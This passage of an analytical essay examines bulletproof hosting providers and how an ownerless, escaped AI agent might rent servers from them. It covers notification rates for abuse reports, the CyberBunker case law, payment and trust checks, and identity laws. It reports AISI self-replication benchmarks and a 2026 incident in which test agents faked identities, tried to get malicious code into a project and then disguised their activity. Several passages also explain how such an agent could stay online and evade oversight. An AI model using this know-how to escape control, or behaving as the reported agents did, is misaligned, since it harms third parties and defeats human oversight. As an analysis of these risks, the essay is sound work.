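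Bijmans and colleagues think government pressure probably led the host they studied to launch a website for takedown requests. Of the reports filed there, 94% led to a swift notification, and the median delay of zero hours suggests software forwarded many of them. Passing on a complaint through the website took the staff little effort, so the higher rate is weak evidence that the host's attitude had changed. The host told customers it forwarded such reports only because the authorities demanded it, and that it did not want to play judge.

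The rates for 2019 and 2020 may also be too high. CyberTip, which the study describes as a Canadian reporting service, kept emailing its reports. The host set up an automatic reply telling it to use the website, and the researchers found 38,425 of these replies. Their data contain only 9,247 CSAM reports from all senders over nine years, so at least 29,000 of CyberTip's messages are missing from the count. Many may have been repeats, but if each was a separate complaint that the host never passed on, the nine-year rate would fall from 45.6% to about 11% at most. The researchers suspect that someone deleted reports from the mailboxes.

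The 85% rate for 2020 counts only complaints that one host passed on, so it is also not comparable with the 84% that the Government of the Netherlands published that October. The government's figure, from Delft's monitoring, is the average share of reported material that hosts removed within 24 hours.

Forwarding a complaint sometimes got material removed. One customer's forums drew 382 CSAM reports between 2017 and 2020. From 2018 on, the host forwarded every report, and the customer deleted the files. Another customer, who ran image-sharing sites, also usually acted quickly. But 585 reports came in over four years, and the host did not close the site until law enforcement forced it to.

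No customer lost their contract over CSAM, though the host did suggest to the forums' owner that they stop working together. It complained of more than 200 reports in a year and a government that was "pushing very hard on us". The study's text dates this exchange to 2020, but the ticket it reproduces is dated July 2012. If the 2012 date is right, the host was complaining of government pressure years before its notification rate rose.

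### What got customers thrown out

Over the nine years, 3,114 customers drew at least one abuse report. The researchers found that the host ended its contract with four of them, all for denial-of-service attacks.

These attacks hurt the host directly, because a server that floods a victim also fills the host's own connections, and other customers' websites slow down or stop responding. They were also the only kind of abuse the host detected itself, using data-centre equipment that flagged unusually heavy outgoing traffic. In January 2012 it told a customer whose server had been attacking for hours that it had slowed the server's connection "to protect other clients".

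The host tolerated far more abuse from customers who did less damage to the network. The customer with the most reports in the malware and phishing category, a reseller of virtual servers, drew more than 18,000 and kept its contract. The host cut off another reseller, with 3,764 reports, in December 2014. It wrote that all the reseller's servers were running scans and password-guessing attacks, and it accused the reseller of offering bulletproof hosting. The reseller objected that the abuse department had never sent it any reports about those servers. After some argument, the two companies continued doing business as usual.

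The host could still take a server offline without ending the contract. When Spamhaus reported a botnet control server, the customer had six hours to fix the problem, and the host suspended anyone who did not respond in time. The suspension would have been serious for a customer who relied on that server.

### Hosts that set out to enable abuse

Bijmans and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from one host, and they doubt that this one was fully bulletproof. They found no sign that it had set out to enable abuse, and they describe a company that did as little as it could about complaints and cared only about avoiding harm to its business. Elsewhere in the study they call it "explicitly willing to condone abuse". Both descriptions can be true, since a company can tolerate criminals without having gone into business to serve them. But moving a football pirate to a "more offshore" address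 comes close to helping a customer resist takedown.

Outside measurements do not settle the matter. Earlier research treated short-lived use of internet addresses as a warning sign, because a host might drop addresses once they were on blocklists. But at this host, 43% of address blocks were used for less than half a year, compared with 47% to 81% at three reputable Dutch hosts.

Hosts that set out to serve criminals also watch the blocklists, but they do so to keep their customers online. According to the US Department of Justice, Aleksandr Grichishkin, a founder of a bulletproof host, monitored blocklisting sites and moved "flagged" content to new infrastructure that he registered under false or stolen identities. SecurityWeek reported that he also told his staff to respond to abuse notices by moving the customer's data to new domains and addresses.

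Zservers went further and deceived a complainant. A Lebanese organisation told the host that someone was using one of Zservers' addresses in a ransomware attack. According to The Record's report on the sanctions against Zservers, one of the men behind the host replied that the address had been cut off, then told a colleague to give the attacker a new one. If Zservers had recorded the exchange in a ticket system, a researcher could have mistaken it for enforcement.

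Blocklisting also threatens some hosts less than others. The Dutch host had its own data centre and thousands of customers, so it had nowhere to move when its whole network was listed. A host that leases its addresses can switch to others, though not every such host gives them up easily. In August 2025, according to Arnold, Spamhaus saw a bulletproof host in the United States buy addresses it had previously rented.

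A police raid is harder to avoid. Arnold describes an unnamed Dutch bulletproof host that removed most of the malware, phishing and botnet controllers from its network after a raid in 2020. Since then, it appears to have limited its customers' abuse mostly to pirated content and similar material, which attracts less attention from security researchers. Nobody has confirmed that this is the host in *Tickets to Hide*.

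Hosts that set out to enable abuse probably also act when a complaint threatens their business, since they too need addresses, connections and freedom from arrest. The percentages probably do not apply to them, because a deliberate host has more reason to move a customer than to make the customer stop. No comparable records exist to show how often such hosts do either.

### Three servers rented by an agent

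If an ownerless agent had rented a server from this Dutch host, the study's rates would give a rough idea of what would have happened. But they are averages from one host between 2011 and 2020, and are not forecasts for any particular server.

If the server is quiet and nobody complains, the host does nothing, because it has no report to pass on and its monitoring equipment has no flood of traffic to flag. The study gives no sign that the staff looked for other kinds of abuse on their own.

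Suppose the agent scans other networks for open ports and draws 100 automated complaints. At the average rate of 3.9%, about four of them would lead to a notification. The agent would probably receive fewer than four notifications, because one can cover several complaints. The host sent 1,046 notifications for 68,546 reports in this category, or about 1.5 per 100.

Even that number may be too high. The average includes listings by Spamhaus, which usually got a response, while purely automated complaints got one less often. Some of the 1,046 messages may not have concerned scanning. From 2017 the host sent 220 notifications under a general heading that mentioned malware, phishing, scans and spam, and the keyword method counted each one in every matching category.

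The host might let an agent keep scanning under certain conditions. In July 2020 it wrote to a customer whose scanning servers were drawing complaints every hour. It allowed scanning only if people could opt out and the servers had a page explaining what they were doing. An agent with no owner could write such a page and keep a list of networks to avoid.

Spamhaus lists the third server. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, its main blocklist covers addresses that send spam, control botnets, scan for vulnerabilities or try to crack passwords. A listing for scanning would lead to a notification about 83% of the time, so the agent would very likely hear from the host.

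The agent could not clear the listing alone, because Spamhaus accepts removal requests only from the provider responsible for the address, and only once the abuse has ended. It also asks how the problem was solved. The agent would have to stop scanning and explain to the host what it had changed, and the host would have to find the explanation good enough to pass on. If the agent kept scanning, Spamhaus could extend the listing to the host's other customers, and the host would have a reason to disconnect the server.

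At this point, how quickly the agent responds could matter more than whether it has an owner. If Spamhaus had listed the server for controlling a botnet, the agent would have had six hours to respond. An agent that checked its mail once a day could lose the server before it read the warning, as could a human customer who was asleep. A host run like Grichishkin's might instead move the agent to a new address.

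## What it means for a host to serve an AI knowingly

A host could follow its own rules and answer every letter from Spamhaus without learning that one of its customers was an AI. Its staff may know any of three separate facts: that a customer uses a server for abuse, who the customer is, and that the customer is an AI with no owner. They may know all about the abuse and nothing about the customer.

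### What two hosts knew

MaxiDed knew in detail about some of its customers' abuse. In one of two support-ticket exchanges that Noroozian and colleagues reproduce, lightly edited for readability, a customer complained that a server was not responding. The operator replied that the server's address had been null-routed (a network was discarding all traffic to it) and assigned a new one with the warning "Don't abuse". The customer pointed out that the package allowed XRumer, a link-spamming program, and claimed to have been running it. The operator told the customer to proceed.

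The customer then asked for a fresh operating system, admitting that the server had also held a botnet controller and XOR DDoS, a program for denial-of-service attacks. The customer added that these might have caused the complaints. The operator reinstalled the system and said the server would be up in a few minutes.

In the other exchange, MaxiDed had suspended a server because of abuse complaints. The customer protested that MaxiDed had known what the server was for. The operator did not dispute this but asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to reconnect it.

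MaxiDed had a commercial reason to know about abuse, because it could charge more for allowing it. The median dedicated server cost $95 a month if the package did not allow abuse and $146 if it did. The administrators disapproved of customers who used the cheaper servers for abuse, because they thought those customers should have bought the more expensive ones.

MaxiDed knew much less about who its customers were. They entered their own country, and some left it blank. Of 308,396 registered accounts, only 6,782 ever bought a server. Most of the others date from three bursts in which someone apparently created accounts in bulk, presumably with a script. Outside those bursts, about three new accounts appeared each day. So MaxiDed's customer list probably included many accounts that no person had typed in, years before AI agents could have rented a server.

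The Dutch host described in *Tickets to Hide* forwarded some complaints without deciding whether they were justified, because it did not want to judge them. Its staff therefore knew that someone had accused a customer, but often not whether the accusation was true. The host could likewise file a message claiming that a customer is an AI without forming an opinion on it.

### The CyberBunker prosecution

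Courts have had to decide how much a host must know before it is guilty of a crime. The fullest answer comes from Germany, where eight people stood trial in Trier for running CyberBunker, the host in the former NATO bunker. On December 13, 2021, the regional court convicted all eight of membership in a criminal organisation but acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes. The leader received five years and nine months in prison, and the lightest sentence was a suspended term of one year. Both sides appealed, and on September 12, 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2023) upheld the convictions and the acquittals.

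CyberBunker deliberately knew very little about its customers. They could order by email from any address, without giving a name or signing a contract, and nobody asked what they would store. CyberBunker said on its website that it did not know who its customers were and had no interest in finding out. The operators could have looked at what was on the servers, but the Trier court could not establish that they ever did.

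Abuse reports could have ended this ignorance, but the operators left about 80% of them unread. They usually ignored the rest too, on the leader's instructions. When they replied, they used a cover name and another company's email address, and falsely promised that the abuse would stop. They then asked the customer to stop, but in the same message they promised to try to keep the customer online regardless of what was on the server. They mostly did not check whether the abuse had ended.

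The Trier court counted 243,786 crimes on three trading platforms while CyberBunker hosted them. Nearly all were drug sales on one darknet market. Under German law, someone who aids a crime need not know its details, but must recognise its essential features, especially what makes it wrong and what it is directed against, or at least accept that it may have them. CyberBunker's operators had accepted that their customers might be committing some kind of crime, which the BGH held was too vague to meet this standard. For some defendants, the Trier court had also found no specific act connected with the servers in question.

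The BGH ruled that learning about a crime afterwards does not turn earlier help into aiding it, so the dates mattered. On August 26, 2014, the leader learned from an email exchange with a customer that the customer's server hosted a cannabis market, and he kept it running. But the last sale in the charges had taken place two days earlier. Six of the defendants found out about the largest market only after police seized a server on May 2, 2019, the day the charged sales ended.

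The operators were convicted because of their policy for crimes they did find out about. They had promised to keep customers online "no matter what", and they regularly went on hosting a site after learning of a specific crime from a complaint or a police inquiry. According to the BGH, a host that does this is aiding the crime. A group whose business plan includes it is a criminal organisation, even if prosecutors cannot prove any of the individual acts of aid they have charged. The bookkeeper knew how the business worked and had accepted that it might be helping drug dealers, and she received three years although the court could not show that she had known of any particular crime.

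German law also exempted hosts from liability for customers' data if they did not know about the data or the illegal activity. The BGH refused to apply the exemption to CyberBunker because it covers neutral storage, and CyberBunker sold storage combined with concealment and protection from the police.

The BGH was stricter about one of the Trier court's figures, that 83.86% of customers had used their servers for crime. The Trier court had calculated it from the servers that police seized on a single day. Because some customers rented several servers and some servers held several customers' sites, the figure did not show the share of customers who used their servers for crime on that day, let alone over six years. The BGH still agreed that criminals had used the great majority of the rented space.

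### Wilful blindness

A person is wilfully blind if they suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it so they can deny knowing it. American courts can treat this as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so carelessness is not enough.

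A host that believes one customer is very probably running a botnet, and tells its staff not to open complaints about that customer's server, would probably meet both requirements. A host that opens no complaints about anyone, because it has one employee and a lot of mail, may not have the necessary belief about any particular server.

The US prosecution of Aleksandr Grichishkin did not depend on this doctrine. He was the founder who monitored blocklists and moved flagged content to new servers, so he could hardly deny knowing which customers had attracted complaints. In 2021 he and three associates pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy, and he received a five-year sentence. As in Germany, the main charge concerned the organisation as a whole, so prosecutors did not have to prove he knew about each theft his customers committed.

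German law leaves a host more room to avoid liability through ignorance. Safferling (2023), in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*, a case note on the appeal, observes that the BGH saw no need to relax the rules on aiding for cybercrime. The court thought parliament had already dealt with any gap by creating a new offence of operating a criminal trading platform, which took effect in October 2021, too late to apply to CyberBunker. Because the offence concerns trading platforms, it would probably not apply to a customer that ran a phishing page or scanned networks.

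Ignorance therefore helped protect CyberBunker's operators, who escaped conviction for aiding more than 240,000 crimes. But a host cannot remain completely ignorant, because it has to read the complaints it receives. CyberBunker switched off a few servers after repeated complaints because it feared that its addresses would be blocked or that its upstream provider would disconnect it.

A host has less reason to avoid learning that a customer is an AI than to avoid learning that a customer is committing crimes. CyberBunker's knowledge was dangerous because it concerned crimes, and the German judgment does not make it a crime to rent a server to a program. If a host learned that a paying customer was an ownerless agent, and the agent was causing no trouble, the host would not be aiding a crime by serving it. If the agent was also stealing, the host's main legal danger would come from knowing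 about the theft.

Knowing that a customer is an AI might even help a host in court. In German law, aiding means helping another person to commit an intentional crime, and a program is not a person. If an ownerless agent emptied bank accounts, the host could argue that it had helped no criminal. No court is known to have ruled on such a case. Prosecutors could still try to charge the host with the theft itself, using the agent as a tool. The host's argument would be weaker if the agent ran a drug market, because the sellers would still be human, and the BGH treated CyberBunker's services to market operators as indirect help to the sellers. The argument would also fail if the police found a hidden owner.

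### Five ways the question could come up

A host serves an ownerless agent knowingly if someone at the host with control over the account correctly believes, with good reason, that the customer is an AI without an owner, and lets the rental continue. This excludes a host that believes a human's false claim to be an AI, and a host whose employee guesses correctly without good reason.

It also matters who at the host has the information. The BGH considered each CyberBunker defendant's knowledge separately. At MaxiDed, the person with the information could have been a merchant, since merchants answered the tickets for their own packages.

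**The host never asks.** A host like CyberBunker would know that many of its customers were criminals, but it would know nothing about the agent beyond an email address and a record of payments. If it kept renting to the agent, it would not be knowingly serving an AI. It would not be wilfully blind to that possibility either, because wilful blindness means avoiding confirmation of a suspicion, and the host would have none. CyberBunker took care not to learn its customers' names, but there is no sign that it wondered whether they were human.

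This could change if agents became common customers. A host might then assume that some of its accounts belonged to AIs, much as CyberBunker assumed that some of its customers were committing crimes. It still would not know which accounts they were.

**Support staff suspect a machine.** A customer might answer every message within seconds, at any hour, in long, faultless paragraphs. An employee who notices this has evidence that software is writing the messages, but a person may still run the account, since people also use language models to answer their mail.

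A host that kept serving the agent on this evidence would not be doing so knowingly. If the employee told the manager, and the manager ordered everyone to stop asking, the host would be closer to wilful blindness. It still would not meet the American standard unless the manager thought it highly probable that the agent had no owner. Few managers would think so while nearly every known agent had an owner.

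The staff could inspect the server, as CyberBunker's operators could have done. They might find an agent's program, its notes and a log of its requests to a model running elsewhere. They could check whether anyone else had logged in or sent the agent instructions. Months without new instructions would suggest that it had no owner, although an owner might have written them all in advance. If the customer had encrypted the disk, the staff might learn almost nothing.

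**The agent says it is an AI.** An agent that says only "I am an AI" might work for a company that has told it to be honest. An agent that says "I am an AI and nobody owns me" is also claiming that no one is behind the account, and it may be wrong. An abandoned agent may not know that its owner has gone, and an agent with a hidden owner may have no record of one.

A human could also easily claim to be an ownerless AI, and might have a reason to. A criminal might hope that police would stop looking for a person, and a researcher might want to see how the host reacted, as one did at MaxiDed. The customer there who confessed to running a botnet controller was easier to believe, because the confession explained the complaints and didn't obviously benefit the customer.

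So the host would know that it had received the claim, but not whether the claim was true. It might test the claim by setting a task that a person could not finish unaided, such as summarising a long technical document within a minute. Success would suggest that a model was answering, but a person could have pasted the document into a chatbot.

Suspending the server would be a harsher test. An owner who depended on it might complain, while an agent running only on that server would stop and be unable to complain. But an agent with copies elsewhere could complain too, and a nervous criminal might prefer to disappear. If the host found nothing to contradict the claim and kept the customer, it would be serving a customer it knew might be an ownerless agent.

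A bulletproof host may not check whether a customer is an AI. MaxiDed's operator responded to a confession about a botnet by reinstalling the server, and a host would need to do even less about a customer's claim to be an AI.

A developer or a police force could tell the host that it was serving an escaped agent. The developer could supply the server's address, the time of the escape and a description of the agent's traffic, which would be much better evidence than the agent's own word. The host would first need to check that the message was genuine, for instance by contacting the company or the police through their published details. The developer could also send a digital fingerprint of the stolen model, a short code computed from its files. If a file on the server produced the same code, the host would know that it had a copy.

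A developer can truthfully say that it no longer controls the agent, but it may not know whether someone else, such as a thief, controls the copy. If the police added that they had found no suspect, the host would have good reason to think that the agent had no owner. If the host was right, continuing the rental would be knowing service. If the message also described a specific crime, continuing would be much more dangerous for the host because of the crime than because the customer had no owner. CyberBunker's operators were convicted for a business built on continuing to serve customers in spite of such messages.

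The host would have to read a developer's message before it could knowingly serve the agent. CyberBunker's operators received a police inquiry about two drug-selling websites, but the Trier court could not rule out that they had read it only on October 30, 2017, a week after the last sale the court had established, on October 23. The inquiry therefore did not prove that they had known in time. A developer's email could easily be among the 80% that go unread. Bijmans and colleagues note that EU law now requires priority for reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers", but this would not cover an AI developer without that status.

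If a newspaper published the internet address of a server it said was running an ownerless AI agent, the host could identify the customer from its own records within minutes. But the host still wouldn't know whether the story was right. A reporter who relied on names and turns of phrase, like the volunteers who searched for OpenAI's agents, could mistake a person's automated account for an ownerless agent.

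The host could check the article against the rental dates, the traffic, any messages to support and, if it could read them, the contents of the disk. It could also ask the reporter or the security firm behind the story for their evidence. If the details matched and the developer confirmed the escape, the host would know about as much as it would from a direct warning. If the host refused to look up the address because it expected the story to be true, that would be a clear case of wilful blindness. The host would also struggle to persuade anyone that it had not heard the news.

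## Sign-up, payment and trust without a person behind the account

To rent a server, an agent would first have to open an account and pay. MaxiDed asked new customers for little information. They gave contact details and a country, chose English or Russian, and paid money into an account balance to spend on servers. They could choose from the catalogue or ask staff for help in a live chat. According to Noroozian and colleagues, about a third of the 6,782 paying customers never logged in to the customer system again after signing up, so MaxiDed earned money from people it hardly dealt with.

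Bulletproof hosts advertise how little they ask about their customers. Kropotov and colleagues write that criminals choosing a host count anonymous payment, with no demand for personal details, among the most important features. Some lawful companies also sell privacy, but only from the public. Domains by Proxy, for example, keeps website owners' names out of public records but discloses them in response to legal requests in copyright cases, whereas a host that never collected a customer's name cannot disclose it.

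### Trust checks without names

An identity check tells a company who a customer is, so that the company or the police can find that person later. A trust check helps the company judge whether the customer will pay, follow the rules and stay clear of the police. A bulletproof host that skips the identity check still needs a trust check. It may need one more than an ordinary host does, because it cannot easily sue customers or report them to the police.

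MaxiDed's sales chat was partly a trust check. The operator asked a researcher posing as a customer, "What are you looking for?" The answer mattered because each server had its own limits. An AI agent could answer this question as easily as a person, and the published excerpt contains no question about who the customer was.

An agent would find it harder to build a reputation. Kropotov and colleagues describe criminal forums that open their more sensitive sections only to members with enough posts or a high enough reputation. They do not report that hosts require the same of customers, but a host that advertises only in such a section benefits from this filter, because newcomers never see the advertisement. A few stricter hosts accept only customers who come with a recommendation, as Intel 471 reported of ccweb.

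A host can accept a recommendation in place of a legal name because the person who gives it has something to lose. If the new customer turns out to be a police officer, the criminal who vouched for them loses standing with the host. The host needs neither person's legal name as long as it knows that the one vouching has dealt with it reliably for a long time under the same nickname.

An ownerless agent could use a nickname too, but it would start with no history. It could quickly meet a minimum post count, since OpenAI's agents posted under 3,700 names on the German wiki. A reputation based on completed deals would take longer to build, because other members would first have to risk trading with it.

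### How MaxiDed collected its money

A host can rely on payment in advance from customers without a reputation. MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods over seven years. Customers never used three of them, and MaxiDed dropped eight others, leaving 12 when police shut it down. Its revenue was roughly $3.4 million, with $1.49 million (44%) coming through the online payment service WebMoney, $1.32 million (39%) in bitcoin and about $577,000 through the other methods.

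MaxiDed changed the payment methods it accepted as some payment companies became harder to use. PayPal became increasingly difficult during 2015, and MaxiDed restricted it to certain customers before dropping it in early 2018. Bitcoin payments had risen sharply at the end of 2013, and MaxiDed added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. Noroozian and colleagues interpret these changes as a response to disruption by payment companies, or to the threat of it. The operators' own ranking of payment methods also showed that they preferred to move to cryptocurrency.

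A payment company can close an account or give its records to the police. Dutch police obtained WebMoney's records for one wallet, covering ten days, and the researchers matched 17 of the 31 WebMoney payments in MaxiDed's own database to those records. So a customer who had told MaxiDed almost nothing might still have left a trail at WebMoney. If an ownerless agent had tried to rent from MaxiDed in 2012, the payment companies' rules about who could hold an account would probably have been a bigger obstacle than anything MaxiDed asked.

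### Why prepayment makes a lawsuit unnecessary

A company that bills after use needs a customer it can pursue for the debt. Amazon could let an agent run up a large bill in May 2026 because a person had opened the account and owed the money. Amazon could have sued that person for refusing to pay, but it could not sue an ownerless agent, which has no name, address or legal status as a defendant.

MaxiDed collected rent in advance, so a customer who disappeared left no debt to sue for. The merchant ordered the server from the upstream provider only after the customer had paid. When the paid period ended, the customer had to pay again or lose the server.

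The customer took the risk that the upstream provider would shut the server down early, because MaxiDed gave no refund for the remaining days. On a server costing $146 a month, a shutdown after ten days would have cost the customer about $97.

MaxiDed's records show that customers limited this loss by paying for shorter periods when their plans were riskier. The table sorts servers by the riskiest activity their packages allowed.

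| Riskiest activity allowed | Servers | Median payment period | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 4,831 | 91 days | 15.7% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | 1,437 | 92 days | 18.2% | 23 |
| Double VPNs, seedboxes | 2,834 | 90 days | 23.0% | 28 |
| Gambling, XRumer, ignoring US copyright notices, counterfeit pharmacies | 3,792 | 61 days | 19.6% | 13 |
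| Scanning | 558 | 46 days | 15.4% | 3 |
| Address spoofing | 804 | 31 days | 19.2% | 6 |

An agent could also pay a month at a time to limit the rent it could lose, but if its only copy was on the server, it would still lose everything else.

MaxiDed banned customers with outstanding debts, except for the operators' own DepFile account. Noroozian and colleagues do not explain how customers who paid in advance fell into debt. They may not have paid for renewals or extra charges such as the $300 "abuse fee". MaxiDed could ban customers without knowing their names, since it only had to close their accounts.

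Prepayment covers the rent but not the damage a customer can do. If a customer's attack put the host's whole network on a blocklist or brought the police to its data centre, a month's rent would cover very little of the loss, and the host could not recover the rest from an agent or an unidentified human. A host that owns its data centre therefore has good reason to want a trusted recommendation as well as money.

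Some bulletproof hosts offer money-back guarantees for servers that fail within a set number of days, according to Kropotov and colleagues. A customer who cannot sue has to rely on the host's desire to protect its reputation to get the guarantee honored.

### Where an agent's money could come from

Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) explains that an address requires only a pair of cryptographic keys. The address is derived from the public key, and the private key authorises payments from it. A program can generate both keys, and nobody has to approve the account, so an agent could have paid a host like MaxiDed in bitcoin.

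Marino and Juels describe existing toolkits that let AI agents create wallets and send payments, and a payment standard, x402, that lets websites charge agents for each request. The standard's designers intended it for lawful business, but an agent would need nothing more elaborate to pay a bulletproof host.

The agent would still need to get the money, which it could earn, steal, or receive from someone who then disappeared. One agent, Terminal of Truths, promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million, enough to rent servers for centuries at MaxiDed's prices. But somebody else had supplied its wallet and the coins in it.

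An agent in that position might also hold a currency the host doesn't take, as MaxiDed did not accept GOAT. According to Marino and Juels, authorities can still exert some control at exchanges, cash machines and other places where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, goods or another cryptocurrency. Many of these businesses must check their customers' identities, though some do it badly. An agent that needed to exchange its coins might therefore face an identity check even if the host never asked for one. An agent that had earned bitcoin would not need an exchange if the host accepted bitcoin.

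Paying in cryptocurrency also reveals something about the customer. On bitcoin's public ledger, anyone can see the amount of each payment and the addresses involved. A host could look up the address that paid it to see how much money that address still held and whether the money had come from an address linked to a known theft.

### How well agents pass as customers

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested whether AI models can do what a customer does. The tests are part of its work on self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself on other machines. They include a simple identity check, because AISI considers passing such checks crucial for a rogue agent to use traditional financial services.

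The first results came in 2025 from the paper *RepliBench*, which tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models could start servers at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. *RepliBench* concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI gave results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. The models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves to a machine and keeping access to it. Because the 60% covers several kinds of task, it does not show that the models could pass identity checks. AISI also warned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

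No newer RepliBench results were known as of mid-October 2026, and the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do. More recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

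In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

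The agent could present itself as several people, which is more than MaxiDed required of a customer. But its invented people failed when they tried to vouch for the code to someone who examined the code. A host that accepts only recommended customers might be just as hard to fool if it ignored recommendations from strangers. It would be easier to fool if it counted recommendations without checking who had made them.

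AISI advised caution in interpreting the incident. It had seen only a few cases, under unusual conditions, and some of the tasks wrongly led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. It was also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The agents were working on a task AISI had set, on AISI's machines, so they had an owner.

One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing website, for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If agents shared a hosting account this way, the host would still see a single customer with a good payment record after a different agent began using the server. Even a long history would then be a poor guide to how the customer would behave next.

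### Recourse, robbery and traps

If a host cheated an ownerless agent, the agent could not sue, because no court is known to treat an AI as a person with legal rights. A human who had rented a server for a botnet would not be much better off, because suing would require giving a name and explaining what the server was for.

Human criminals do have other remedies. Kropotov and colleagues note that resellers sometimes mediate disputes between hosts and customers. They also found a website that compared more than 1,000 hosting services, with customer reviews and a "Bulletproof Rating". Because buyers and sellers are anonymous, a host often relies on its reputation to attract customers, so a bad review from a respected criminal can lose it business.

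An agent could write a review too, but readers would have little reason to believe it, so even a truthful warning might be ineffective. They might suspect that it came from a competitor or the police. Kropotov and colleagues do suggest using covert accounts to spread doubts about a host's security.

Trust matters because the host controls the machine. Kropotov and colleagues write that bulletproof services using hijacked or briefly leased servers offer "no secrecy", since someone could steal the data or police could seize it. Hosts with their own data centres promise more privacy, but customers have to trust that promise, because a host that can move a virtual server to another country can also keep a copy of it.

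The host's copy of the server could include the agent's instructions, its notes and the passwords it uses to reach a model running elsewhere. With these, the host might be able to run the agent for its own purposes. If the server also held the private key to the agent's wallet, the host could spend the money, and the agent could not reverse the payment.

Encrypting the disk would make this harder, but a running program usually keeps the keys it needs in memory, where whoever controls the underlying machine may be able to read them. Marino and Juels describe a network that runs agents confidentially on specialised hardware. An agent at a bulletproof host would have that protection only if the host offered such hardware and it worked as promised.

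A host's temptation to steal from an agent would depend on how much of the agent's money it could reach. MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale, or about $29 a month on a server rented for $146 a month. If the host could take $10,000 from an agent's wallet, it would need more than 28 years of commissions on that server to earn the same amount. An agent that kept only next month's rent within the host's reach would hardly be worth robbing. A careful human criminal would take the same precaution, but an agent with only one server might have nowhere else to keep its money.

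There is no known case of a bulletproof host robbing an AI agent. Kropotov and colleagues do not say how often hosts rob human customers, so the risk cannot be quantified. A host could also suspend the server and demand a fee, as MaxiDed did, and an agent that existed only on that server could not pay.

The host might also be suspicious. The customer who asked MaxiDed for a server to run malware was a researcher, and police had been intercepting data from MaxiDed's customer system for more than two years before the takedown. A host might think an unknown customer who claimed to be an AI without an owner was part of another experiment or a police operation.

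In 2026, a host could reasonably have suspected that someone was reading an AI agent's records. Many of the agents known to have acted on the open internet belonged to AI companies or official testers, who could read what the agents had done. After its incident, AISI, a government institute, reviewed the records of all 122 runs. If one of its agents had rented a server, AISI would have had the agent's side of the conversation with the host. An escaped agent would not be sending its records to anyone, but the host could not easily tell the difference.

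Hosts are not always so cautious. MaxiDed's operator, for example, sent the researcher links to servers. A host that wanted the sale might respond to an AI's strange story in the same way, as long as the payment arrived.

### Laws that require a name

Russia's Federal Law 406-FZ, passed in 2023, requires hosting companies to identify their customers before providing a server. Since February 2024, only companies on a register kept by Roskomnadzor have been allowed to offer hosting in Russia. An ownerless agent could not honestly meet the identification requirement, because it is neither a person with identity documents nor a registered company.

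In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a narrower rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal had not become binding by early 2025, and no final rule since then is known.

The European Union's main rules on online identification do not require a host to identify everyone who rents a server. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell through them, and the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires that data about people who register domain names be verified.

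No known study examines whether bulletproof hosts comply with the Russian law. A host in Russia has more reason to obey Roskomnadzor than to obey a foreign agency, but a host willing to break the law could also keep false customer records. Kropotov and colleagues found that successful bulletproof hosts use fake identities to register their own companies, so they could easily invent a customer too.

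Resale makes these laws harder to apply. MaxiDed's merchants got servers from 394 upstream providers. A provider that checked its customer's identity would have identified the merchant but not an agent using the server, unless the merchant and MaxiDed had also checked their customers.

An agent that only wants to avoid an identity check may not need a bulletproof host. Kropotov and colleagues found that many small, lawful cloud providers readily accepted bitcoin or other anonymous payments, so an agent that drew little attention could rent from one of them instead. If laws requiring identity checks closed that option, even a harmless agent would have a reason to look for a host that ignored them.

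## Customers refused because they draw attention

Notoriety can make a customer a liability even if they pay in advance and break none of the host's rules. The Dutch host in *Tickets to Hide* suggested parting ways with one forum owner partly because of government pressure. Publicity played a larger part in two other refusals, one by Russian-language crime forums and one by DDoS-Guard, a Russian company that protects websites from denial-of-service attacks. The forums and DDoS-Guard are not bulletproof hosts in the strict sense, but both took customers whom other businesses had refused or would have refused.

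### The ransomware ban of May 2021

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups that write it recruit affiliates, who break into networks and share the ransom. In 2021, they did much of this recruiting on the forums XSS, Exploit and RAID. That May, the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried around 45% of the fuel for the US East Coast. The pipeline was down for six days, fuel ran short, and President Biden hinted at action against ransomware gangs.

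On May 13 the administrator of the hacking forum XSS banned ransomware advertising. "There's too much publicity," the administrator wrote, adding that the word "ransomware" had become "dangerous and toxic" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021). In another passage, reproduced by the security firm Cyble, the administrator complained that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was having to make excuses to Russia's "friends" overseas. Exploit, another forum, issued a similar ban a day later, also complaining of the attention, and RAID followed within hours, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*.

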